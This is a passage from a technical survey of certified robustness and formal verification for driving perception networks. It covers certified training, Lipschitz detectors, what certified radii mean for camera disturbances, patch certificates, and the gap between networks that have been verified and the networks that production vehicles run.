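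### Certificates and robustness tests

No one appears to have certified a complete multi-camera bird's-eye-view network. Ladner and colleagues describe no networks of this type. The closest work, COMMIT, certifies smoothed detectors that use one camera, one lidar or both, and only for simulated scenes.

Randomized smoothing could in principle provide a certificate, because it needs no bounds for attention or sampling. The 900 queries produce a list of fixed length, which median smoothing requires, but noise may change which query detects which object. With the 2,000 noisy copies that Chiang and colleagues used for ordinary detectors, certifying a single moment would require the network to process 12,000 camera images. The noise would also affect the stored grid unless the specification held the grid fixed.

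The existing evidence comes from tests. RoboBEV, a 2023 benchmark by Xie, Kong and colleagues, measures how much accuracy bird's-eye-view networks lose under disturbances such as fog, snow, motion blur and missing cameras. Like other tests, it gives no guarantee for disturbances it does not include.

Missing cameras are an exception, because six cameras give only 63 combinations in which at least one fails completely. A developer can run the network on all 63 for a recorded scene with a fixed stored grid. If the network still detects the pedestrian in every case that leaves her in view, the test has covered the whole specification for that scene, and no bounds are necessary.

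## Training detectors and segmentation networks to be verifiable

Developers usually train a perception network for accuracy alone and consider verification only afterwards. They can instead train the network so that its guaranteed bounds stay tight, or build it from layers that limit how much its output can change when the input changes. Both approaches make proofs easier but can reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

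### Why a robust network can be hard to verify

Suppose a network computes the margin between "pedestrian" and "background" as

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(0.5 + wx) − ReLU(0.5 + wx)

for an input x between −0.2 and 0.2. The two ReLU terms cancel, so the margin is always 1 and the network is perfectly robust. But IBP bounds each term separately. With w = 5, each ReLU receives an input between −0.5 and 1.5, so both neurons are unstable, and IBP can only show that the margin is at least −0.5. Ordinary training has no reason to change w, because w does not affect the output.

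In real networks, the intervals grow quickly. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters and 64 input channels computes each output as a weighted sum of 576 values. If every weight is 1/24 or −1/24, typical outputs are about as large as typical inputs, but the interval becomes 576/24 = 24 times as wide. If we ignore the ReLUs, two such layers widen an interval of ±1/255 to ±2.3, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

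Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, does not solve this problem. It makes networks far more resistant to attacks but gives no guarantee, and a stronger attack may still succeed (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Among the networks Tjeng and colleagues timed, an adversarially trained one had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as one of the same design with certified training.

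### Losses computed on worst-case bounds

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Certified training computes this loss from the bounds. Let z_k be the correct class's margin over a rival class k, and let z̲_k be a lower bound on that margin for every allowed image. The verified loss is

L_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−z̲_k)), summed over all rival classes k

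The ordinary loss L uses the same formula with the actual margins. In the example with one rival, the two losses respond differently to w:

| w | Input range of each ReLU | Lower bound on the margin | Ordinary loss | Verified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The verified loss pushes w towards zero. At w = 2, both neurons are already stable and IBP can prove the property. The smaller weight does no harm in this example, but in a real network the loss also shrinks weights that are needed to tell classes apart.

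Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt to the verified loss until even the loose IBP bounds become tight. They combined it with the ordinary loss:

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver

Training starts with κ = 1 and lowers it to 0 while the perturbation radius grows to its final value. Without this gradual increase, training tends to be unstable.

Newer methods add an adversarial loss L_adv, which is the ordinary loss on the worst image that an attack finds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes the two as estimates of the same worst-case loss from opposite sides. The attack may miss the worst image, so L_adv can be too low, while loose bounds can make L_ver too high. MTL-IBP mixes them:

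α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv

If L_adv is 0.4, L_ver is 3.0 and α is 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.66. A larger α favours provable robustness over ordinary accuracy. SABR instead applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image rather than to the whole perturbation set. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, but this does not make the later proofs unsound, because a verifier checks the finished network.

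### The price in accuracy

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Images | L-infinity radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
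|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so guaranteeing robustness to changes of eight grey levels lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than 30 percentage points.

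At the smaller radius, the verifier partly limits the accuracy that can be proved. The wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the timed-out images are robust. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the standard CNN-7's verified accuracy only from 35.49% to 36.83%, so further progress there has to come from training. The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 832 hours of computing time.

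Progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has been slow. Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods with the same automatic search. At 8/255, one of their plain IBP networks reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% certified accuracy, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for an MTL-IBP network. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was clearly better, with 79.87% standard and 64.54% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for plain IBP.

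Many published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

Verifying the MTL-IBP networks from their search at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest. The researchers recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

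### What this implies for larger images

The certified networks classify fewer than half of TinyImageNet images correctly, even though these images have only 64 by 64 pixels. Image size is not the only reason, because the dataset also has 200 classes instead of ten. A Cityscapes image has 512 times as many input values as a TinyImageNet image, and the table gives no evidence that certified training would keep its accuracy at that size.

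Depth is a greater obstacle than computing the training bounds, since IBP needs little computation. A network that has to recognise a car 500 pixels wide usually needs more layers than one for tiny pictures. If training limits the growth of the intervals to a factor of 1.5 per layer, they become 17 times as wide after seven layers but more than 600 million times as wide after 50. A deeper network therefore has to satisfy a stricter limit in each layer, which leaves it less freedom to fit the data.

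A street scene also contains many objects. If 90% of objects are certified and the results are independent, every object in a scene of ten is certified only 35% of the time.

### A runway detector trained with interval bounds

The clearest example of certified training for a detector comes from aviation. According to Lébé and colleagues, *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (Ashutosh Kumar Nirala and Soumalya Sarkar, 2025) used IBP both to train and to certify a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways. The inputs were 128-by-128-pixel crops from the LARD dataset, and the certificates cover L-infinity perturbations. Lébé and colleagues give no perturbation radius or accuracy for this detector, so we can't tell from their account whether it lost as much accuracy as the classifiers did.

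A detector's loss has separate terms for classes, confidence scores and box positions, and interval bounds can replace the actual outputs in each. One way to do this, which may differ in detail from the runway detector's loss, is:

- **Class:** use L_ver for every candidate box that should detect an object.
- **Score:** use the lowest possible score for those candidates and the highest possible score for candidates on background.
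- **Position:** for a coordinate between t_low and t_high with the target t\*, use the larger of (t_low − t\*)² and (t_high − t\*)².

For example, if a coordinate lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and its target is 0.2, the position term is 0.04. The sum of all terms is an upper bound on the detector's loss for every allowed image.

This bound can be very pessimistic because it assumes that every candidate receives its own worst-case perturbation at the same time. In a detector with 845 candidates, most lie on background, and training has to keep the highest possible score of each background candidate low. This can lower the scores of real objects too, so a detector in a vehicle could miss pedestrians. The loss leaves out NMS, so a low loss does not prove that the final list of boxes is correct.

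The runway task is also much easier than driving. A Cityscapes image has 128 times as many pixels as a runway crop and contains several kinds of object.

### Limiting a detector's sensitivity by design

Lébé and colleagues' own detector, LipSSD, limits how far its internal values can move when the image changes. A function f is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ for every x and δ

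The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly for a deep network is intractable, but multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound. If each of 16 layers can triple a change, the bound is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, which is too large to be useful. If each layer has a constant of 1, the bound for the whole network is also 1.

For an affine layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. LipSSD keeps all the singular values close to 1, because small ones would weaken the gradients that training needs. The training program repeatedly replaces the weight matrix M with

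1.5·M − 0.5·M·Mᵀ·M

This changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating it takes a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. LipSSD also replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups and so preserves their norm.

Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, but the finished detector runs at normal speed because its weights fit into ordinary convolutions. A variant called SLipSSD gains accuracy by rescaling the layers, which loosens the limit.

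The table gives mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on unchanged images and then under the attack that reduced it most. Lébé and colleagues used six attacks on Pascal VOC and KITTI, and four on a sample of 1,000 LARD images.

| Dataset | L2 size of attack | Detector | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 3 | SSD | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Pascal VOC | 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.0% |
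| Pascal VOC | 3 | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% |
| KITTI | 1 | SSD | 79.8% | 20.9% |
| KITTI | 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| KITTI | 1 | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% |
| LARD | 1 | SSD | 95.1% | 1.6% |
| LARD | 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 15.4% |
| LARD | 1 | LipSSD | 94.8% | 20.3% |

On KITTI, which contains real street scenes, robustness improves with little or no loss of accuracy. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects instead of three, LipSSD loses 22 points. Part of this loss may come from training without pretrained weights, which were not used because they do not meet the constraints.

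The same approach worked for FCOS, a detector without anchor boxes. On KITTI, it raised the detector's result under the worst attack from 35.1% to 69.0%, but lowered its result without an attack from 78.7% to 74.7%.

These are test results, and a stronger attack could lower them. Lébé and colleagues state that their work does not provide a certified detector. They left the box-position predictor unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict such numbers, so the limit on how far class scores can move when the input changes does not extend to the boxes. Thresholding and NMS are also unchanged. They excluded transformer detectors because constraining self-attention in this way is still an open problem, so the approach does not yet extend to networks such as BEVFormer.

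### Segmentation networks with a built-in limit

Segmentation avoids the problem with box positions because its outputs are class scores. Massena and colleagues' networks use similar constraints and do provide certificates. No published work appears to apply IBP training to street-scene segmentation. The other established option is to train on noisy images for randomized smoothing.

Their limit applies to all the outputs together, so an attacker has to divide one budget among the pixels. Let rᵢ be the certified radius of pixel i on its own. An attack of size ε can change a set of pixels only if the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε². The program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares until they exceed ε². Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. If each pixel is checked separately, the first three could change. But the squares of those three radii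 add up to 0.0106, which is more than ε² (0.01), so no single attack can change all three.

The guarantee can be much weaker for one important class than for the whole image. For a network that finds polyps in medical images, the bound at a radius of 0.1 allowed it to miss up to 61% of the polyp pixels.

### Whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy

A vehicle meets ordinary images far more often than attacked ones, so lost accuracy is itself a safety cost. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95% of CIFAR-10 images right and fails on every attacked image. With a share p of attacked images, it is as accurate as the standard CNN-7 certified at 8/255 when

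95(1 − p) = 57.19(1 − p) + 35.49p

This gives p = 0.52, so the certified network is guaranteed to be better only if more than about half of all images are attacked. If we treat average precision as the share of correct detections, the same calculation for LipSSD and the ordinary SSD on KITTI gives about 6%. In these tests, SLipSSD does better than the ordinary SSD both with and without an attack.

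The case for redesign therefore depends on what the developer changes. Limiting a network's sensitivity to input changes seems worthwhile, even without a certificate, where it reduces accuracy as little as it did on KITTI. Some changes that simplify proofs also reduce accuracy only slightly, such as the average pooling that Brückner and colleagues used. Replacing a vehicle's main detector with one trained on worst-case bounds would be hard to justify if it lost as much accuracy as the certified classifiers did.

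A developer could instead keep the accurate detector and add a small certified network with a narrower task, such as deciding whether something blocks the lane directly ahead. The vehicle could then brake when either network reports an obstacle, as in the earlier example with a camera and a lidar. False alarms from the small network would make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which can cause rear-end collisions, so the small network would need high ordinary accuracy too.

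## What a certified radius means on a driving image

A Cityscapes image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has 6,291,456 colour values. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a certificate with an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.05 of a grey level if every value changes equally, which is far too little to see. It covers a change of 127 levels if only one value changes.

### From radii to grey levels

If k values each change by m grey levels, the L2 distance is m·√k/255. Changing every value of a Cityscapes image by one grey level therefore gives a distance of 9.8. The table applies the formula to three radii. The smallest and largest come from the SegCertify experiments of Fischer and colleagues.

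| L2 radius | Even change to every value | Values that can change by one level | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.017 levels | 1,879 | 43 levels |
| 0.50 | 0.051 levels | 16,256 | 127 levels |
| 0.82 | 0.083 levels | 43,722 | 209 levels |

Turning a single pixel from black to white changes all three colour channels fully, so it moves the image a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is more than any of these radii.

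The conversion depends on the pixel scale. Fischer and colleagues trained their network with the same kind of noise as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. Many image networks divide the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225 before the first layer. If a program added the noise after this step, a radius of 0.17 would equal 0.04 on the original scale.

The L-infinity radii of 0.0004 to 0.0008 for Cohen and colleagues' runway detector correspond to 0.1 to 0.2 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and to even less if they run from 0 to 255.

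### Radii below one grey level

Cameras usually deliver 8-bit images, in which every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level in at least one value, so their L-infinity distance is at least 1/255, or about 0.0039. A ball with a smaller radius around an 8-bit image therefore contains no other 8-bit image. If the network receives such images directly, running it once on the image at the center checks the only input in the ball that the camera could deliver.

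However, most networks do not receive the camera's values directly. Cohen and colleagues resized their images to 256 by 256 pixels, and resizing produces fractional grey levels. If a program averages blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, changing one original pixel by one level moves the average by 1/64 of a level. A radius of 0.0004 allows six of the 64 pixels in every block to rise by one level, so the ball contains many images that a camera could produce.

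A proof with a tiny radius can also cover numerical differences between programs that prepare images. If two programs resize the same picture and their results differ by 0.05 of a grey level, a proof at 0.0004 around one result covers the other. The proof does not cover rounding inside the verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in an earlier certifier, one of which is an inevitable result of using floating-point arithmetic.

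### How large ordinary disturbances are

The figures below estimate how much common disturbances change a Cityscapes-sized image. They are calculated from simple assumptions, not measured on a particular camera.

| Disturbance | Assumption | Typical change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | A mid-grey pixel collects 5,000 electrons, half its capacity | 1.8 levels | 18 |
| Exposure | 1% more light, typical pixel value of 0.4 | 1 level | 10 |
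| Compression | Signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, a high quality | 2.6 levels | 25 |
| Motion blur | One edge, 100 pixels high, blurred over 3 pixels | 50 levels at the edge | 4.8 |
| Rain | One bright streak of 2 by 40 pixels | 30 levels in the streak | 1.8 |

The noise figure comes from the physics of light, which gives a pixel that collects N electrons a random error of about √N. The blur assumes a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 10-millisecond exposure, and a pedestrian 10 m away walking across the view at 1.5 m/s. The edge separates a dark coat at level 50 from a wall at level 200.

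Even the single rain streak lies outside the largest radius in the SegCertify results, but the network does not necessarily fail outside that radius. Random noise spreads over 6.3 million directions, so very little of it moves the image towards an error. If the nearest error lay behind a flat boundary at a distance of 0.17, sensor noise of 1.8 levels, with a total length of 18, would move the image only about 0.007 towards it. At σ = 0.25, SegCertify adds noise with a total length of about 630 to each copy of the image, and its smoothed network still labels most pixels correctly.

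Exposure, blur and rain are more worrying because they change neighbouring pixel values together. The resulting patterns can resemble the edges and textures a network relies on, so the argument about random directions does not apply to them.

Certifying much larger radii with the same method is difficult because the noise would have to be strong enough to hide the objects. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) divides the image into groups of pixels to keep it more visible under the noise, which is similar to shrinking the image in SegCertify.

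### Brightness and contrast

A specification can instead describe a disturbance by its cause, for example with a single number for the change in brightness. The allowed images then form a curve that can extend far beyond any certified ball. With their tightest bounds, Cohen and colleagues certified 94.4% of runway boxes for a brightness change of one grey level.

They also tested contrast changes, which multiply all pixel values by a common factor. The certified share was 82.5% at a setting of 0.01, 58.8% at 0.02 and 38.1% at 0.03. If these settings are relative changes, 0.03 changes a white pixel by about eight levels. Pixel values can change much more when a car leaves a tunnel.

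The anchor-based detectors of Brückner and colleagues tolerated more. YOLOv3-tiny passed on every runway image at a brightness setting of 0.1, which would be about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person would notice that change, and few deterministic certificates for detectors cover a visible change.

### Camera motion

Shifting or rotating an image is a simple model of camera motion, but even this causes technical problems. Rotating an image twice by 1° does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 2°, because the program interpolates and rounds each time. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore bounds the interpolation error separately. Shifting an image also leaves a gap at the border, where a real camera would capture new parts of the street. *TSS* (2020) treats two successive shifts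 as equivalent to one combined shift if the program fills this gap with reflected pixels, but not if it fills it with black.

The MetaRoom benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses tiny camera movements in three-dimensional space. A car at 50 km/h covers the shift of 0.01 mm in less than a microsecond. At a focal length of 50 pixels, which is plausible for images 56 pixels wide, the turn of 0.00025° moves the picture by 0.0002 pixels. With ordinary interpolation, this would change even an edge between black and white by less than a tenth of a grey level. MetaRoom projects a cloud of points instead, so a point can jump to the next pixel and cause a larger change. Even so, the many proofs on this benchmark are not evidence that a classifier tolerates the vibration of a moving car.

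Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify much larger movements for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. When a camera moves, a formula called a homography gives the new position of every point on a flat surface. For a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at distance a from the image centre takes its value from the original position

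f · tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a turn of 1° moves the picture by 17 pixels at the centre and by 22 pixels at a = 500. A two-dimensional shift cannot reproduce this difference. For pure rotation the formula also holds for scenes that are not flat, because no object moves in front of another.

As the angle varies, the value of one pixel follows a curve. The program needs straight lines below and above this curve to pass to a verifier:

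1. It samples the curve at several angles and fits a candidate line below it.
2. It calculates an upper limit L on how fast the gap between line and curve can change.
3. It uses L to bound the largest amount by which the line rises above the curve anywhere between the samples.
4. It lowers the line by that amount, after which the line is a sound bound.

For example, suppose the line is too high by 0.02 at one angle and by 0.03 at another, 0.2° away, and L is 0.2 per degree. Between those angles, the line can be too high by at most 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program accepts values only up to 0.04, so it splits the interval and samples again.

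Durand and colleagues tested turns of up to 5° and shifts of up to 1 m on 100 images from each of three datasets. They certified 5% to 73% of the handwritten digits and 7% to 83% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the direction of movement. They certified none of the German traffic signs in any direction.

The traffic-sign result is less conclusive than it looks, because the verifier timed out on 178 cases and the linear bounds include images that no camera movement produces. The networks come from VNN-COMP, where no tool has proved any of the binarized traffic-sign classifiers robust to even one grey level of noise. A better classifier might improve the result, but verification already took about an hour and a half on average.

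A runway classifier trained without a robustness objective also did poorly. The method certified 16% of its test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°. Durand and colleagues assume that nothing hides the flat object as the camera moves. Parked cars and pedestrians do not meet that assumption, so certifying them requires a three-dimensional model of the scene or, as in COMMIT, a simulator.

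### Patches

A printed sticker can change a small area completely, so neither norm describes it well. A square patch covering 1% of a Cityscapes image is about 145 pixels wide, and changing it from black to white gives an L2 distance of 251. Patch certificates instead limit the patch's area and allow any pixel values inside it.

One way to guarantee a classification against an adversarial patch is to classify many narrow strips of the image separately and take a vote. If a strip is 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, the patch touches at most 50 of the strips that start at successive pixels. A class that leads by more than 100 votes therefore wins whatever the patch shows, and this guarantee is deterministic. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers make this type of method much faster, so that it is only two to five times slower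 than an ordinary ResNet classifier, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

Detectors need a different method because a strip may not contain a whole object. ObjectSeeker, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, masks everything on one side of a line, runs an ordinary detector on the rest of the image, and repeats this for many lines. If one of these masks covers the whole patch and the detector still finds a pedestrian in the rest of the image, the patch cannot make ObjectSeeker miss that pedestrian. Accuracy without an attack fell by only about 1%, and certified robustness was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than in earlier work. The certificate does not cover attacks that make the detector report objects that are not there.

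For segmentation, Maksym Yatsura and colleagues introduced Demasked Smoothing in 2022. It hides different parts of the image, fills each gap with a second network and compares the segmentations. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, it certified that an average of 48% of pixels would keep their correct class under a patch covering 0.5% of the image. For a 1% patch, it certified 64% of pixels under a weaker guarantee, which ensures only that the system detects an attack. These patches are large enough to represent a real sticker, but a sticker on a lorry grows in the image as the car approaches and may soon exceed the certified size.

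### Do small norm balls matter for road safety?

The argument that they do not can be stated in four steps:

1. The certified balls contain almost none of the changes that weather, lighting and motion cause.
2. Larger balls cannot solve this problem.
3. Perception errors on the road come mainly from such changes and from unfamiliar scenes, not from tiny worst-case changes.
4. Certificates for small balls therefore say little about road safety.

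The estimates for exposure, blur and rain support the first premise, and Durand and colleagues make the same point about changes of viewpoint. Sensor noise is a partial exception, because a network can tolerate it even when the noisy image lies outside the ball.

A distant pedestrian shows why the second premise is right. Suppose she covers 20 by 50 pixels and differs from the road behind her by 50 grey levels. The images with and without her are then 10.7 apart in L2 distance. No detector can have certificates with a radius above 5.4 for both images, because the image halfway between them would need two different answers. Yet brightening every value by one grey level moves an image by 9.8. The problem is the shape of the ball, since a harmless change in lighting and the removal of a person are about equally large in L2 distance. A better specification would allow a range of exposures and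 add a small ball for changes the exposure model leaves out.

The third premise is a claim about accidents, which verification results cannot settle, and it leaves out deliberate attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the general name for norms such as L2), defend norm balls as a useful model of an attacker in theory and in practice. A certificate ends the cycle in which every new defence is broken by a stronger attack. Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in principle, because under mild assumptions about the data a perfectly accurate and robust function with limited sensitivity exists. The pedestrian example is consistent with this, but it limits the radius at which such a function can exist.

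For a vehicle, the defence is strongest if an attacker can alter the camera data but has to keep the changes small, for example because a monitor would notice larger ones. Without a monitor, an attacker with access to the data has no reason to keep the changes within a distance of 0.17. An attacker without access has to use stickers or light, which change the image far more.

Cohen and colleagues make a more modest case for such certificates, calling stability under plausible disturbances a minimal requirement for confidence. A detector that stops detecting a runway after a change of less than one grey level has a defect worth investigating, even if no camera would produce that exact image. However, a developer needs a counterexample, not just a failed proof, to establish such a defect.

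## The distance to the networks that vehicles run

Tesla, Waymo, Mobileye and most carmakers do not publish the model files that their vehicles run, so outsiders cannot count the networks' inputs or list their operations. The main exception is openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. *comma.ai openpilot*, an independent summary, reports more than 20,000 users and 325 supported car models.

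### The two networks in openpilot

Version 0.11 of openpilot, which comma.ai released in March 2026, runs two driving networks in the car. The first is a FastViT vision transformer. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), it takes one image from a narrow camera and one from a wide camera, each with 128 by 256 pixels and three channels, for a total of 196,608 values. It condenses these into 1,024 numbers called features. The second, a small transformer, reads the features of the last two seconds at five frames per second, or 10,240 values. It outputs the curvature the car should follow and its acceleration.

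Cohen and colleagues' runway detector also has 196,608 input values, and openpilot's second network has only slightly more inputs than the competition's small YOLO, which has 8,112. The number of inputs therefore does not distinguish openpilot from the networks that researchers have verified.

These figures are only partly confirmed. comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, confirm the two designs and the two seconds of memory, but give the image size only for the simulator used in training. An older openpilot network took two consecutive frames as 393,216 input values. If the current one does the same for each of its two cameras, it has 786,432 inputs. Neither source gives the number of parameters.

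The simulator is a separate, much larger network that never runs in the car. It generates driving video from which the second network learns. It has 2 billion parameters, up from 1 billion in *Openpilot 0.10.1 Released* and 500 million before that. The networks in the car have to fit on a Snapdragon 845, a smartphone processor, and run 20 times per second.

### Larger driving models

Autoware, an open-source software project for automated driving, supports VAD, a network that plans a route directly from camera images. The dimensions of the version in *tensorrt vad* are public, but that version is for the simulator CARLA, so it is not evidence of what production cars use. It takes six colour images of 640 by 384 pixels, or 4.4 million values, and a top-down grid from the previous frame. The grid has 106 by 200 cells with 256 numbers per cell, which adds 5.4 million values.

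NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that uses surround cameras and has 32 billion parameters, three times as many as its predecessors. NVIDIA offers it to developers as a basis for their own systems, so cars may not run it at this size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 64 GB of memory, more than the 24 GB on the largest GPU in the verification competition.

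Waymo's published model is also a simulator. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how it creates rare situations for training, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The simulator's size would be a poor guide to the network in a Waymo car.

The first five rows of the table list verified networks, and the last four list driving networks. The runway detector's parameter count is an estimate from its layer sizes, and YOLOv3-tiny's input count assumes colour images.

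| Network | Input values | Parameters | Main operations | Past frames | Output | Property and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO | 8,112 | unclear | Convolution, ReLU | none | 845 candidate boxes | A candidate keeps class and score; proof |
| Competition vision transformers | 3,072 | up to 76,000 | Attention, batch normalization | none | Ten class scores | Class stays the same; proof |
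| Runway detector | 196,608 | 17 million | Convolution, fully connected layers | none | One box | IoU of at least 0.5; proof |
| YOLOv3-tiny for runways | 49,152 | 8.7 million | Convolution, average pooling | none | Candidate boxes | Sufficient IoU under brightness change or blur; proof |
| HRNetV2 for street scenes | 6.3 million | 65.9 million | Convolution | none | A class for each pixel | Pixels keep their class under 99% of random changes; statistical |
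| openpilot, first network | 196,608 | not stated | Vision transformer | not stated | Features, lanes, car ahead | none known |
| openpilot, second network | 10,240 | not stated | Transformer | 2 seconds | Curvature, acceleration | none known |
| VAD for CARLA | 4.4 million, plus 5.4 million stored | not stated | Transformer, top-down grid | previous grid | Trajectories, objects, map lines | none known |
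| Alpamayo 2 Super | not stated | 32 billion | Vision-language model | not stated | Driving actions, text | none known |

VAD also differs from the verified networks in its arithmetic, because its image-processing part runs in half precision by default. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to half precision can change it by up to 0.0005, which is about as large as the noise radii in the runway proofs. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not cover such a network, even if a verifier could handle its size.

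### How the cost grows

Linear bounds need roughly one coefficient for every pair of a neuron and a varying input. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of neurons and the number of varying inputs, so the memory needed can grow sixteenfold.

The number of unstable neurons also grows with image size. If the share of unstable neurons stays the same, quadrupling the image's area quadruples their number. A network with 20 unstable neurons has at most about a million cases to check, while one with 80 has up to about 10²⁴. Good bounds can eliminate most of these cases, but they are not guaranteed to.

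One competition benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its generator, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 instances, but SuperSimple, which never splits neurons, decided only 52.

An unsupported operation can stop a tool altogether. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. At the time of the 2026 competition, Agate could not process operations whose output size depends on the input, such as non-maximum suppression, where the number of boxes kept depends on the image.

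### Linear bounds for a one-megapixel image

This memory estimate is for a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in which all 3 million values vary independently. Each neuron has one lower and one upper bound, both linear functions of the inputs, and each coefficient takes 4 bytes. The network uses 3-by-3 filters. Its first two layers each halve the width and height, the next three leave them unchanged, and the last convolutional layer outputs a map of 31 by 31 positions. The first, fifth and last convolutional layers have 64, 128 and 512 channels respectively.

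| Layer | Neurons | Inputs that affect each neuron | Memory for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 million | 27 | 3.5 GB |
| Fifth | 8 million | 2,883 | 185 GB |
| Last | 492,000 | 3 million | 11.8 TB |

This leaves out the coefficients that must be zero. Storing them too would take 384 TB for the first layer. The backward pass in CROWN needs more memory than the table shows because, on its way to the inputs, it expresses the last layer in terms of the first layer's 16 million outputs, which takes 63 TB.

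A program can avoid holding all this at once by processing the neurons in batches, keeping the resulting limits and deleting the coefficients. With 16 GB available for coefficients, a batch can hold 125 neurons, so the last layer takes about 3,900 backward passes. If only a tenth of its neurons need linear bounds, about 390 passes are enough. Batching uses less memory but takes longer, and branch and bound may have to repeat part of the work for many cases.

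Other techniques store far less from the start:

- Interval bounds need two numbers per neuron, or 128 MB for the first layer.
- For a brightness change, only one input varies. Each bound then consists of a slope and a constant, and the first layer needs 256 MB.
- Splitting the network into parts, as CoVeNN does, limits how far back the coefficients have to reach.
- Sampling methods and networks with a built-in sensitivity limit need no linear bounds at all.

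Even with unlimited memory, the bounds after dozens of layers may be too loose to prove anything.

### When boxes and lanes no longer steer the car

An end-to-end driving model learns to map images to driving commands without relying on boxes or lane lines. comma.ai says it has shipped models of this kind since 2021. openpilot's first network still outputs lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, but according to *openpilot 0.11*, the end-to-end system uses these outputs only for display, apart from a fallback that relies on the output for the car ahead.

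A proof that the lane lines stay within 10 cm would therefore not limit the steering error. The run-time monitor in *Certified Control*, which compares openpilot's lane lines with the camera image, would not limit it today either, because the car could leave its lane while the display shows perfect lines. The distance to the car ahead is still worth verifying for one of openpilot's two modes, in which a conventional controller sets the speed using this distance and radar.

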